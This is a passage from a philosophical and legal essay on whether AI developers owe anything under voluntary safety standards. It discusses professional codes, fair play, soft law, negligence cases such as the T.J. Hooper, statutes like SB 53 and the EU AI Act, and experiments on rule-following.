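The wording of the codes would not have settled the matter for him, because it wasn't obvious that "the public" included astronauts, who worked for Thiokol's client. Luegenbiehl and Davis answer such questions by asking what engineers want the rule to do, which is to protect them from having to use their knowledge in ways they think wrong. A rule that covered only dangers facing everyone more or less equally would hardly ever do this, so Luegenbiehl and Davis reject that reading. The same method would help with an AI standard that requires an "independent" evaluator without defining the word. A firm that depends on the developer for most of its income wouldn't count, because developers and the public want outsiders who can report bad news without putting their business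 at risk.

Byrne (2000), reviewing Davis's book *Thinking Like an Engineer*, objects that Davis never considers whether engineers have moral responsibilities that don't depend on a code. This omission seems serious in Lund's case. Even if no engineering society had ever written a code, Lund would still have had alarming evidence about the O-rings, and seven people would still have been about to board the shuttle.

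Luegenbiehl and Davis point out that ordinary morality often lets us weigh other people's safety against our own interests. For example, a parent may drive a child to school even though this slightly raises the risk of a fatal road accident. But that risk is tiny, and Lund had reason to think the risk to the astronauts was not. He probably had a duty to refuse, at least unless they knew about the danger and accepted it. He may also have treated other engineers unfairly, but he wronged the astronauts most. Likewise, if a developer breaks a safety commitment and someone is hurt, the unfairness to rival companies is a minor part of what it did wrong.

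### When a code is a living practice

Davis's argument works only if engineers generally follow the code. Luegenbiehl and Davis accept that otherwise the code would be a "dead letter" and Lund would have no professional reason to comply. Davis holds that when most people ignore a standard, we are obliged to be willing to help make it general practice, but not to follow it in the meantime.

Suppose ten developers must each decide whether to test their models. Testing costs a developer 1. Each developer gains 0.3 from every *other* developer that tests, because an accident at one company frightens away everyone's customers. The table shows how well they do compared with when nobody tests.

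| Number that test | Each developer that tests | Each developer that skips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.7 | none skip |
| 9 | +1.4 | +2.7 |
| 5 | +0.2 | +1.5 |
| 4 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| 1 | −1.0 | +0.3 |

When nine of ten developers test, all nine are better off than if nobody did, and the tenth gets the same protection without testing. Davis would call that cheating if the tenth had been taking part in the practice. The practice still benefits its members when five of them test, but not when only four do. Those four would need another reason to continue, such as the danger their own models pose.

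Five out of ten is hardly "general compliance", so Davis would presumably require more. The prior safety duty applies even before a living practice exists.

It can also be hard to tell whether a practice is living. Luegenbiehl and Davis treat the Thiokol engineers' recommendation as evidence that engineers follow the code. But the engineers may simply not have wanted seven people to die. Byrne reports that Davis and his colleagues studied ten Chicago-area firms and found that the engineers weren't conscious of codes, though they did stress safety and quality. Davis can accept this finding, since he and Luegenbiehl say that engineers can follow a code without knowing it exists. But ordinary decency, or companies' fear of losing customers, would explain the finding just as well. Better evidence would be engineers doing something that the code requires and ordinary morality doesn't, and counting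 on other engineers to do the same.

Davis also says a business with a code of ethics isn't a profession. The members of a profession organise themselves to earn a living by serving a moral ideal, in ways that go beyond what law, the market and ordinary morality require. Employees of a business are its agents rather than its members, and its owners earn a profit rather than a living. He excludes trade associations too, because their members organise to serve their own interests. A voluntary safety framework therefore doesn't turn a developer's staff into a profession, and neither does a joint commitment by several developers.

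Companies can still take part in a cooperative practice, since Davis says that many groups with ethical standards aren't professions. But their staff may lack the protection that Lund had. If an engineer refuses to approve a release because of her employer's framework, that framework doesn't commit engineers at other companies to support her or to refuse to replace her. She may not be able to appeal to the engineering codes either. According to Byrne, Davis doesn't count software engineers as true engineers, partly because their code differs too much from the engineering codes.

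### Companies that benefit without joining

C never said it would follow the standard, so it isn't cheating as a participant who ignored it would be. But C may benefit from the evaluations other developers pay for. In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed that when people accept restrictions under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. This idea is usually called the principle of fair play, and it would apply to C if benefiting is enough to create the obligation.

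Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that enjoying the benefits of a scheme isn't enough to oblige you to contribute to it. He imagined that your neighbours set up a public address system and assign every adult in the neighbourhood a day to run it by playing records, reading the news and telling amusing stories. Your turn comes after 138 days. You have enjoyed listening, perhaps even opening your window to hear better. Nozick thought you clearly don't have to give up your day, because nobody asked whether you wanted the scheme and you might have preferred no broadcasts to a day's work.

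John Simmons draws a less sweeping conclusion in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*. He distinguishes receiving a benefit from accepting it. You accept a benefit if you try to get it and succeed, or if you take it willingly and knowingly. Some benefits, such as clean air, come to you whether you want them or not. To accept one of these, you must understand that it comes from other people's cooperation and think the benefit worth what they ask in return. Someone who hears the broadcasts on the way to work has only received them.

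This suggests that C's obligations depend on what it does. If customers generally trust AI models more because other developers get evaluations, C benefits from that trust but hasn't accepted the benefit, since it could avoid it only by no longer selling models. If C applies for access to the incident reports that participants share and uses them to fix its own models, it has accepted a benefit and should contribute its own reports or pay towards the cost. C also accepts a benefit if it advertises that "leading AI models undergo independent evaluation" and leaves customers to assume that this includes its own, though the more serious objection to that advertisement is that it misleads people.

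Even when C owes a contribution, that contribution doesn't necessarily have to be an evaluation. C can instead share the results of its own equally safe method, if these are useful to the others. Similarly, someone who has eaten at a shared table should bring food or pay a share, but needn't cook the dish that the host suggested.

George Klosko, another political philosopher, thinks acceptance isn't necessary when the benefit is something everyone needs, such as national defence. Preventing an AI disaster might qualify. But he also requires that the benefit be worth the burden of contributing, and that the burdens be shared fairly. An outside evaluation of C's model would add little to anyone's safety, because C's own method is already as safe. The argument applies more strongly to B, whose untested model may undo the safety that the others' contributions provide.

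Davis's argument covers only morally permissible practices, so whether participants can complain when someone ignores their rules depends on what they are doing. Byrne describes a lawsuit against the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which adopted code language on boiler safety recommended by an engineer with ties to an established company. This helped the company drive a competitor out of business, and in 1982 the US Supreme Court upheld a large award of damages against the society. A small developer doesn't cheat its rivals by ignoring a rule they wrote to drive that developer out of the market.

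### Whether other people's commitments can bind C

Laura Valentini's argument from respect for other people's commitments would apply to C even if C had accepted no benefits. In her 2023 book *Morality and Socially Constructed Norms*, she asks when a society's norms, such as rules about queueing, give people moral obligations. She traces any such obligation, in *The Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, to a broader duty to respect other people's permissible and authentic exercises of agency.

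On this view, as on Davis's, the committee that wrote a standard would only provide the text, and any obligation C had would depend on the people committed to the standard. They would have to be committed to the rule itself, so a developer that follows a standard to please an insurer hasn't made a commitment for C to respect.

In *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, Nieswandt (2024) doubts that we have any such duty. Vegetarians may be deeply committed to a norm against eating meat, but respect for them doesn't seem to require everyone else to give it up. Valentini could reply that this would burden meat-eaters too much, but that doesn't seem to answer the objection, because even people who don't much care for meat don't owe it to vegetarians to stop eating it.

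In *Moralism and Realism in Theorizing Social Norms*, Adams (2024) thinks that Valentini turns too many social failings into moral wrongs. When he lived in Germany, he kept crossing the road against red lights, and passers-by sometimes scolded him. He accepts that they were entitled to and that he may have been rude, but he denies that he wronged them. He also points out that, on Valentini's view, someone who stole a colleague's pen in a reasonably just world would wrong the colleague, every fellow citizen committed to the rule of law, and everyone abroad committed to the international order, which could come to billions of wrongs. Similarly, engineers who care about the standard may be right to think C stand-offish even if C has not violated their rights.

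Jiménez objects that respect for people can't require us to follow rules they have never heard of. This objection seemed weaker against a short standard than against a legal system, but it is strong again when committees revise their standards. Valentini's reply for legal systems is that people can be committed indirectly, by accepting that whatever counts as law should guide behaviour. Engineers at other companies may likewise be committed to "whatever the committee adopts", including next year's edition, which none of them has read. But if C owes these engineers anything, it is because of the rules they know and care about, so C doesn't have to follow a new clause merely because they agreed in advance to accept it.

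### What A, B and C owe

What A owes depends on what it did when it endorsed the standard. If it only said that the standard was good, it has no obligation to follow it, just as a critic who recommends a book has no obligation to buy it. If it told customers that it would get an evaluation before each release, it owes them those evaluations. If it signed an agreement with other developers, it owes them at least an explanation when it departs from it, and more if they have paid for evaluations in the belief that A would too.

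B has promised nothing, but if it uses the other developers' incident reports or takes advantage of their reputation, it owes them a fair contribution. Contributing wouldn't make its model safe to release, however.

C owes the other developers a contribution only for benefits it has accepted, and it can often make that contribution without getting an outside evaluation. It owes its customers an honest description of its method. If a customer asks whether C follows the standard, C should say that it doesn't and explain what it does instead.

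### What A owes if it withdraws

Guzman and Meyer note that states choose soft law partly because they can renounce or revise it more easily than a treaty. A's co-signatories presumably knew this about their own agreement, so they can't expect A to stay forever. But what A must do before leaving depends on what it told people. If it promised evaluations for two years, it can't cancel the second year by announcing that it has changed its mind, because only those it promised can release it. If it said it would follow the standard while it took part, it may leave.

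Timing matters even when A is free to leave. Suppose a hospital dropped one of its own security checks because A had undertaken to get outside evaluations, and the hospital would need 60 days to restore the check. A should give at least 60 days' notice before it releases a model that no outsider has evaluated, or keep getting evaluations until the hospital is ready. A should also write to customers it knows are relying on it, since few people check a company's website for changes. If A already has a model waiting for evaluation, it should normally have that model tested before it leaves. Otherwise people will reasonably suspect that it withdrew because it expected the model to fail.

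The law has a parallel. Emerson argues that even non-binding guidance from US government agencies can create interests that the law recognises when people rely on it to make plans and investments. An agency that wants to reverse its guidance may then have to consider those interests, though it can still go ahead.

A's departure can also hurt the other developers. In the earlier table, when five developers test, each gains 0.2, but if one leaves, the remaining four each lose 0.1. They took that risk when they relied on a group small enough for one departure to matter, so they have no claim on A to stay indefinitely. But A should give them time to find a replacement or decide whether to continue. It should also contribute its share for the time it used their reports, including its own undisclosed incidents.

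A doesn't have to keep following a standard it discovers is harmful. If the recommended test requires A to give evaluators a copy of the model, and A learns that thieves have broken into the evaluators' computers, it should stop sending copies at once and explain afterwards. Scanlon's principle allows this because it makes an exception for special justification. A drop in A's profits wouldn't normally qualify, since A gave the assurance so that people could count on the evaluations even if they became expensive.

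## How courts and legislatures treat non-binding standards

Suppose Developer A stops following the standard and releases a model that no outsider has evaluated, and the model shuts down a hospital's computers. If the hospital sues, a judge may have to decide how much it matters that a committee with no legal power had recommended an evaluation. Courts and legislatures have long asked whether a non-binding text creates a legal duty or is only evidence of one.

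Courts and legislatures settle only what the law requires. A court can find a standard legally irrelevant even though a company that ignored it behaved badly, and a legislature can fine people for breaking a standard that nobody had good reason to follow. But judges have to explain their decisions, and some of their reasons would count morally even if there were no courts. For example, the hospital's reliance on A's endorsement would still matter.

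### How a text can become custom

States can have legal duties under international custom without signing anything. A customary rule exists when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. According to Shelton, a non-binding text can record an existing customary rule, make an emerging rule definite ("crystallise" it), or help a new rule form later.

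The International Court of Justice considered all three possibilities in *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969). West Germany disagreed with Denmark and the Netherlands about how to divide the seabed. Under a 1958 convention, the boundary between neighbours would normally be the line equidistant from their coasts. Germany's coast curves inwards, so equidistant lines drawn from both sides would have left it with a small area. Germany had signed the convention but never ratified it, so the convention didn't bind Germany as a treaty. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the equidistance rule bound it anyway, as custom. The Court disagreed, by 11 votes to 6:

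- *The convention did not state an existing rule.* The experts who drafted it had proposed equidistance hesitantly and partly as an experiment.
- *It did not crystallise an emerging rule.* States that joined could opt out of the article on equidistance, which would be odd if they thought it expressed a rule binding on everyone.
- *It had not generated a rule since.* Denmark and the Netherlands pointed to about 15 boundaries drawn by equidistance. But more than half of the states concerned had joined the convention or soon would, and nothing showed that the others thought they had a legal duty to use that method. The Court observed that states also follow diplomatic ceremony almost without exception, out of courtesy or tradition.

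Denmark and the Netherlands also argued that Germany had accepted the rule by its conduct. The Court said that Germany might have lost the right to object if it had clearly and consistently accepted the rule and the other two had suffered harm by relying on its acceptance, but it found no evidence that they had.

Germany's position was a little like Developer C's, and the Court's reasoning suggests looking at why developers adopt a standard. If nine out of ten buy outside evaluations because their insurers insist, that doesn't show that they feel obliged to, just as 15 boundaries drawn by equidistance didn't show that states felt obliged to use that method.

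The comparison has an important limit, though. If enough states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, the law comes to require it, but believing that morality requires something doesn't make it so. Duellists sincerely believed that honour required them to shoot at each other, and they were wrong. If every developer believed that it had a moral duty to get an outside evaluation, the belief alone wouldn't create the duty, though it might be good evidence that evaluations prevent harm, and other people might come to rely on them.

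Dissent can weaken a non-binding resolution as evidence of law. In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly had passed many resolutions declaring their use illegal. The Court said that such resolutions, though not binding, can be evidence that a rule exists or is emerging. Whether they are depends on their content, how they were adopted and whether states accept the rule as law. But many states had voted against several of these resolutions or abstained, and a number of states still relied on nuclear deterrence. The Court concluded that the resolutions showed deep concern about nuclear weapons but did not establish a customary rule against using them.

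The nuclear powers' objections therefore helped prevent the rule from becoming law. If the largest AI developers all denied having a duty to test their models, that might similarly prevent a custom from forming in their industry, but they would still have the prior safety duty.

One document can contain several kinds of rule. Shelton cites Kenneth Abbott's suggestion that the UN's Guiding Principles on Internal Displacement, which concern people forced from their homes within their own country, contain existing law, new applications of existing rules, and new principles drawn by analogy with existing ones. AI standards similarly mix existing duties with specifications.

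### The dispute over soft law

The French jurist Prosper Weil wrote in 1983 that non-binding instruments are "simply not law at all". Others have called soft law an oxymoron or an incoherent idea. Sheppard (2014), in *Norm Supercompliance and the Status of Soft Law*, traces this scepticism to a strict form of legal positivism, which holds that a norm counts as law only if it obliges people.

But legislatures also pass statutes that oblige nobody. Sheppard notes that a North Carolina statute names the grey squirrel as the official state mammal. He also describes a federal law on the care of disabled people, under which the federal government and the states "both have an obligation" not to fund institutions that fall below minimum standards. The US Supreme Court held in 1981 that the section containing these words only encouraged better care. So a body with full legal power can use the word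 "obligation" in a text without creating an obligation.

Treaties can be soft in a similar way. Alkan Olsson, in *Four Competing Approaches to International Soft Law*, gives the example of the UN climate convention, under which developing countries' performance depends on whether rich countries provide money and technology. He thinks such clauses are almost impossible to breach. Lawyers can also disagree about whether a document is binding. The US State Department described the Yalta Agreement, made by the Allied leaders in 1945, as a statement of common purposes, but the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht thought it contained definite rules that might be legally binding.

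Guzman and Meyer defend soft law as a category and treat it as a spectrum between binding treaties and purely political positions. They discuss SALT II, a 1979 arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1982 the Reagan administration announced that it would not seek ratification but would keep to the treaty's limits as long as the Soviet Union did. Both sides followed the treaty for several years. Whether we call this soft law or mere policy does not determine whether either side would have wronged the other by stopping without warning.

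The Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits may be the best-known success of soft law. Made under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, it limits the loans and guarantees that governments may offer to help their exporters win foreign customers. *We Need to Cut Off the Head of the King* (Goldmann, 2012) notes that the Arrangement contains detailed requirements, much like a treaty, but describes itself as a non-binding "Gentlemen's Agreement". Citing a 1989 study by Andrew Moravcsik, Goldmann writes that most states observe it most of the time.

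This record shows that a rule can work without legal force, but not why governments follow it. They may feel honour-bound, or they may want to avoid a subsidy race that would cost all of them money. If a government cheats, its rivals can match its offer, so even a government that feels no obligation has some reason to comply.

The Arrangement is a gentlemen's agreement, but a binding treaty also gives it legal effects outside the group that wrote it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) prohibits most export subsidies, but its subsidies agreement exempts export credits that follow the Arrangement's interest-rate rules. A WTO member can use this exception as a defence even if it doesn't take part in the Arrangement.

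Goldmann objects to the view, held by some scholars, that soft law should count as law because it does the same job. By that test, the OECD's international school rankings would also count as law, since they too push governments to change their policies. A ranking changes what people believe about schools, so a critic can answer it by showing that it is wrong, whereas a rule tells governments what to do and stays in force even if someone finds a mistake in the reasoning behind it. An AI safety benchmark is like the rankings in this respect. A low score may embarrass a developer into improving its model, but the publisher has not necessarily demanded anything.

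Goldmann also reports an argument by the international lawyer Jan Klabbers that moral agreements can't bind as legal ones do, because negotiating and adopting moral principles is contrary to the nature of morality. Klabbers seems right about principles, since two developers can't make recklessness permissible by agreeing that it is. But states and companies can negotiate about what each of them will do. For example, two developers can promise to send each other incident reports by Friday.

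"Soft law" is therefore too broad a category to help much in deciding what anyone morally owes. It covers promises, advice, forecasts of future legislation and statements of existing law, and people have different reasons to take each seriously.

### What a non-binding clause does

The International Law Commission is largely a non-binding body. The General Assembly created it in 1947 to study international law and make recommendations for codifying and developing it. In 2026 the Commission provisionally adopted five draft conclusions on non-legally binding international agreements.

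The Commission defines non-legally binding international agreements as written agreements between states or international organisations that "as such" create no rights or obligations, and have no other binding effects, under international law. Fife (2026), the chair of its drafting committee, explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that the words "as such" leave room for other consequences. For instance, a non-binding agreement might help a court interpret a treaty, or might bind a participant under its own national law.

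Whether an agreement is legally binding depends on what the participants intended. If they didn't say, lawyers have to consider all the evidence together. The agreement's title doesn't settle the question. In a dispute between Somalia and Kenya, for example, the International Court of Justice found that a "memorandum of understanding" was a treaty.

The Commission's adviser on the topic, Mathias Forteau, at first proposed that an express statement by all the parties would be "sufficient" to show whether they meant to be bound. The Commission weakened this to "normally sufficient" for statements that an agreement is *not* binding. Fife explained that other clauses may contradict the disclaimer. For example, an agreement might call itself non-binding but also set up a procedure for settling legal disputes under it. Santalova, in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*,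 mentions two codes of conduct on maritime security, each of which declares itself non-binding except for one provision.

The drafters deliberately excluded private entities, so the conclusions don't apply to AI companies, but the same method would be sensible for their commitments. A developer that calls its commitment voluntary but appoints a panel to rule on breaches has given the public mixed signals. We should read the whole document before deciding whether "voluntary" cancels the assurance in the rest of it.

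The Commission has postponed the question of whether good faith limits what states may do after making a non-binding agreement, which is the question most relevant to moral obligation. According to Santalova, members were also cautious about estoppel, a legal principle that can stop someone going back on a position that others have relied on. Governments would have little reason to negotiate non-binding agreements if they could never rely on them, but they would stop making them if courts enforced every expectation the agreements raise.

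Non-binding agreements can give governments a way around their legislatures. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway collected more than 3,000 that the US government had made with foreign counterparts. They point out that the executive can make these agreements without Congress's approval, and until recently didn't have to report or publish them. Bypassing the legislature makes soft law quick to adopt, but it can also weaken soft law's claim on people who had no say in it. An official who signs such an agreement may owe the other side an explanation for breaking it, but it is harder to see why the official's fellow citizens would.

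### The T.J. Hooper

Negligence law is a closer comparison for AI developers, because it concerns whether someone took reasonable care not to harm others. Its most famous case about industry practice began in March 1928, when the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and two barges sank with their cargoes.

A government station at Arlington broadcast weather reports twice a day. Other tugs in the area had received the forecast or a similar one, and their masters took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* carried on. Their owner hadn't supplied radio receivers, and the masters' own sets weren't working.

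No statute required tugs to carry radio receivers. A federal law required some ships to have radio *transmitters* so that they could call for help, but it did not address receiving weather forecasts. The trial judge held the tugs responsible, finding that nearly all tugs on the coast used radio. Their owner appealed, and in 1932 Judge Learned Hand upheld the decision for a different reason.

Hand didn't accept that the industry had a custom of equipping its tugs with radios, because only one company did so and the rest left it to their crews. But he didn't think the owner's liability depended on a custom. A suitable set was cheap and fairly reliable, and it gave the barges great protection. He wrote that reasonable care is usually what most people in a trade do, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts have to decide what care requires, and some precautions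 are so important that an entire industry's failure to take them is no excuse.

In a 1947 case about another barge, Hand expressed the idea as a formula. An owner is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident without it and *L* is the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the probability, *P* should be the reduction.

Suppose an outside evaluation would cost Developer B $3 million and cut the chance of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%. It would reduce the expected loss by $5 million (0.01 × $500 million), which is more than it costs, so skipping it is unreasonable regardless of how many rivals buy one. If Developer C's own method has already reduced the risk to 1%, and an outside evaluation wouldn't reduce it further, C has no reason under the formula to pay for one.

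Industry practice can be evidence for the figures in the formula, though it isn't one of them. If most developers pay for outside evaluations, that suggests *B* is affordable and that people who know the business think the reduction in risk is worth having. If none do, the evaluations may be useless, or developers may be saving money while other people bear the risk. Hand thought that when some companies had adopted a device and others hadn't, a court could conclude that the first group was right and the others "too slack".

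American courts generally treat a company's departure from a published safety standard as evidence of negligence, and its compliance as evidence of reasonable care. A jury can still find that the standard was too strict or too lenient.

Medicine has been a partial exception, because courts have often let doctors' usual practice define what patients can expect. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State refused to do so. Eye specialists didn't routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, since it is rare at that age. The court quoted Hand and held the doctors of a 32-year-old woman, who had lost much of her sight to the disease, negligent for not giving her a simple, harmless and inexpensive test. Critics could fairly reply that judges are worse than doctors at deciding which tests are worthwhile. The same worry applies to AI, since a jury may understand very little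 about how a model works. That is a reason for judges to listen carefully to a standards committee, but not to let an industry define its own duties, particularly if the people it endangers aren't its customers.

*The T.J. Hooper* applies fairly directly to the moral question, because the prior safety duty also depends on what is reasonable. A standard can help show what that duty requires, but a developer that follows a weak standard can still be reckless. The formula is only a rough guide to that duty, because it counts a dollar of loss to a stranger the same as a dollar of savings to the company, although the stranger never agreed to the risk and won't share in the profits.

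### Statutes that refer to voluntary texts

A legislature can give a voluntary text more legal effect than a court would. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework for its most advanced models. The framework must describe the company's approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

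SB 53 makes a developer's voluntary framework legally binding, although the developer still writes much of it. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days and explains the reasons. A developer that removes a demanding test may comply with the law and still wrong a hospital that relied on the test.

Legislatures can also make compliance with a voluntary text a defence. Under an Ohio law of 2018, a business sued over a data breach has a defence to certain claims if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Businesses don't have to use any of these frameworks, and ordinary negligence law applies to those that don't. An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have given AI developers a similar defence against claims for injury or damage if a state-approved private organisation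 had certified their models.

A defence like this can make legal duties differ from moral ones. Suppose a certifier approves B's model, and B then finds a serious danger that the certifier missed. If the defence still applies, an injured person may lose in court, even though B knew about the danger and its certificate didn't make the risk any more reasonable.

Under the European Union's AI Act, private European standards organisations write technical standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a *harmonised standard* in the EU's official journal, the Act presumes that a system which follows the standard meets the requirements that the standard covers. Companies may meet those requirements another way, but they must then show that they have done so.

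In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's top court even held that a voluntary standard written by a private body was part of EU law. An Irish builder had complained that the stone beneath a youth centre had swollen and damaged the building. The court held that the harmonised standard for such stone was part of EU law because EU legislation gave it legal effects. The private body could not have given the standard those effects by itself.

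The Act also provides for a *code of practice* for developers of general-purpose AI models. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Until a harmonised standard is available, a developer may rely on the code to show that it meets its obligations. Signing is voluntary, and relying on the code does not give a developer the presumption that comes with a harmonised standard. A developer that follows neither must show that it has other adequate means of meeting its obligations.

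| Law | Legal effect of the voluntary text | A company that prefers its own method |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Its published framework becomes a duty | Can put the method in its framework and must then follow it |
| Ohio data law | Compliance is a defence to certain claims | Must rely on ordinary negligence law |
| SB 813, early version | Certification would have been a defence | Would have relied on ordinary negligence law |
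| EU harmonised standards | Compliance creates a presumption | Must show that it meets the Act |
| EU code of practice | A way to demonstrate compliance | Must show other adequate means |

None of these laws would force C to abandon a method that is equally safe and meets the law's other requirements, though some would make C prove more than a company that follows the recommended text. The moral argument about expertise leads to roughly the same conclusion about C.

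The EU rules also fit the distinction between a vague duty and its specification. Without the harmonised standard, developers would still have the same legal obligations under the Act and would lose only a convenient way to show that they have met them.

### Greenberg's moral impact theory

These cases seem to assume that law and morality are separate, so that a court can tell us only about the law. In *The Moral Impact Theory of Law* (2014), the legal philosopher Mark Greenberg argues instead that our legal obligations are the moral obligations that arise when legal institutions change what we morally ought to do.

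On Greenberg's theory, when a legislature's action changes people's moral obligations, the resulting moral obligations are their legal obligations. Suppose a parliament requires companies to report AI incidents within 72 hours. Companies may then have a moral obligation to report within that time because voters chose the legislators fairly, because other companies will do the same, or because emergency services will plan around the deadline. On what Greenberg calls the standard picture, by contrast, a legislature creates a legal obligation by saying that people must do something, and the obligation's content is what the legislature said.

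Greenberg doesn't count every moral effect of a government's actions as a legal obligation. If a government orders officials to persecute a minority, the order may create a moral obligation to hide the victims, but nobody would call that a legal obligation. Greenberg therefore includes only obligations that come about in the "legally proper way". Roughly, a legal system is supposed to improve people's moral situation, and an order that creates a duty to resist it makes that situation worse.

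Legal positivists hold that what counts as law depends on social facts, such as which statutes a parliament passed and which sources judges accept. They can agree that a good statute changes what people morally owe, but they regard this as an effect of the law, not the law itself. Two strong points support their view. First, laws that required people to return escaped slaves created no moral obligation to do so, yet it seems natural to say that they were the law and that people were right to break them. Second, people who disagree deeply about morality can often agree on what a statute requires, which is one of the main reasons to have statutes. If we had to settle what is fair before we knew what the law was, the law could hardly help us settle disputes about fairness.

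Greenberg could answer that a wicked statute is still a statute, and that we call it law because officials enforce it. He could add that lawyers already argue about more than what a text says, including what purpose it serves and whether it is fair to apply it to someone who had no warning. But a positivist can explain these arguments too, for example by saying judges have legal permission to consider fairness when the legal sources don't settle a case.

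The theories classify soft law differently. For a positivist, a NIST recommendation isn't law unless a statute, court or other accepted source makes it so, even if everyone ought to follow it. Greenberg's theory leaves the question more open. NIST is part of the US government. If its recommended format for incident reports becomes the one every developer reads, a developer with a duty to warn others may become morally obligated to use it. Greenberg would have to decide whether a recommendation that expressly disclaims legal force can create an obligation in the legally proper way. He has some reason to say no, because the disclaimer states that companies remain free to choose.

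If the same recommendation came from ISO, which isn't a legal institution, and developers adopted it just as widely, the obligation to use the format wouldn't be a legal one on either theory. But the developer would have the same reasons to use the format, since other companies still couldn't read a warning in any other form.

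## What experiments show about rules nobody enforces

Whether a recommended format or a code of ethics creates a duty depends partly on whether people follow it and whether they expect each other to. Economists and psychologists have measured both in experiments with rules that nobody enforces.

Experiments measure what people do, what they expect and sometimes what they think they ought to do. They can't show that anyone is *obliged* to follow a rule, because people can feel bound by a rule that gives them no real reason to act, as the duellists did, or fail to feel a duty they have.

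### Waiting at a red light

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, tested how many people would obey a nearly pointless rule. They recruited most of their 14,034 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for money. In the basic task, each participant moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then to a finishing line. They started with 20 money units, worth $1 in total, and lost one unit every second. The light turned green after 12 seconds. The researchers told participants that they would earn most by moving as fast as possible, but that the rule was to wait for green. Participants acted alone and anonymously, and jumping the light carried no penalty and hurt nobody.

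About 66% waited, giving up roughly half their possible earnings. The rate was 70% among people who went straight to the task and 58% among those who first had to answer questions about what waiting would cost them. In another version, a grey area and a cross replaced the traffic light, in case people were just following a habit from the road, and 60% still waited.

Other people then read the instructions and guessed how many participants had waited. The median guess was 60%, which was about right, and 90% thought that most people would consider jumping the light at least somewhat inappropriate. So a single sentence from a stranger was enough to make people expect compliance, even though they could see no purpose in the rule. This supports one claim in the argument from salience, that announcements change expectations.

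In another group, 28.5% said they would wait if no more than a fifth of other people did, and 56% said they would if more than four-fifths did. Across the experiments, Gächter and his colleagues estimate that about 23% of people follow the rule whatever others do or think, and about 30% follow it only if enough others do or approve.

In a further version, participants repeated the task while watching the circles of up to six earlier participants. When they saw nobody else, 77% waited. Watching others who all waited made little difference, but seeing one rule-breaker in a group of two or more cut the rate by about eight percentage points. When all six jumped the light, only 55% waited. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, also found that seeing violations leads to more of them. If developers behave similarly, news that one company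 has skipped its tests could weaken the practice of testing more than news of full compliance would strengthen it, and a weaker practice could change what the other companies owe each other.

In the last series, the researchers gave participants a moral reason to wait by setting aside $1 for the Red Cross and cancelling the donation if they jumped the light. This raised compliance only from 55% to 61%. Adding a 10% chance of losing all their earnings if they jumped made almost no further difference, while a 90% chance raised compliance to 78%. The instruction alone accounted for most of the compliance, though most people would say that taking a dollar from a charity matters more than disobeying a pointless instruction. Compliance rates are therefore a poor guide to the strength of people's moral reasons.

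It is hard to see whom participants would have wronged by jumping the light, since the researcher had told them how to earn more by breaking the rule and had chosen not to penalise them. One could argue that they still had some obligation to wait, because they had accepted money to take part and the researcher had asked them to follow the rule, much as Enoch asked his colleague to read a draft. But feeling bound would not be enough to create that obligation, because a researcher could then give people a duty to lose 50 cents just by typing one sentence.

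Gächter and his colleagues accept that some participants may have complied because an experimenter wanted them to. They don't consider this a flaw, because rules always involve demands and they wanted to study how people respond to them. But it makes the results less relevant to a standards body, which, unlike the experimenters, doesn't usually pay the people it addresses. The stakes were also tiny. Hoeft et al. (2025) connect Raz's account of legal rules with evidence that, when stakes are low, such rules simplify people's decisions instead of giving them more to weigh. That might explain why fewer people waited after they had worked out the cost, which a company deciding whether to delay a major release will certainly have done.

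### Announcements that help people coordinate

When a traffic light breaks down, drivers will often obey a bystander who steps into the junction and directs them. Each driver would like to go first, but they all want to avoid a crash. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, studied this kind of situation with a *hawk-dove game*. Two players each choose whether to insist or give way, and one player's earnings in dollars are:

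| | Other player gives way | Other player insists |
|---|---|---|
| Player gives way | 1 | 0 |
| Player insists | 2 | −1 |

Two developers choosing a file format both gain if they choose the same one. This game is a harder test of whether announcements work, because recommending that one player insist and the other give way produces a winner and a loser.

The researchers recruited 103 students. Eight served as leaders, and the rest played about nine rounds, each against a different anonymous opponent. In some sessions, a spinner pointed to one of the two possible recommendations before each round. In others, a leader wrote the recommendation on a blackboard. The researchers chose some leaders by lottery and others for their scores on a quiz about a recent election. They privately told the leaders what to write so that the recommendations would match the spinner's, and they told the players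 they could ignore the recommendations.

Without any message, players made the choice the researchers would have recommended 51% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. The figure rose to 65% with the spinner, 74% with a leader chosen by lottery and 76% with a leader chosen by quiz. Only the quiz winners did significantly better than the spinner, and the researchers detected no difference between the two kinds of leader.

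The spinner produced more than half of the increase that the leaders did, although it had no expertise and nobody could owe it obedience. Self-interest can explain why players followed it. Suppose the spinner tells you to give way, and you think there is a 70% chance that your opponent will insist:

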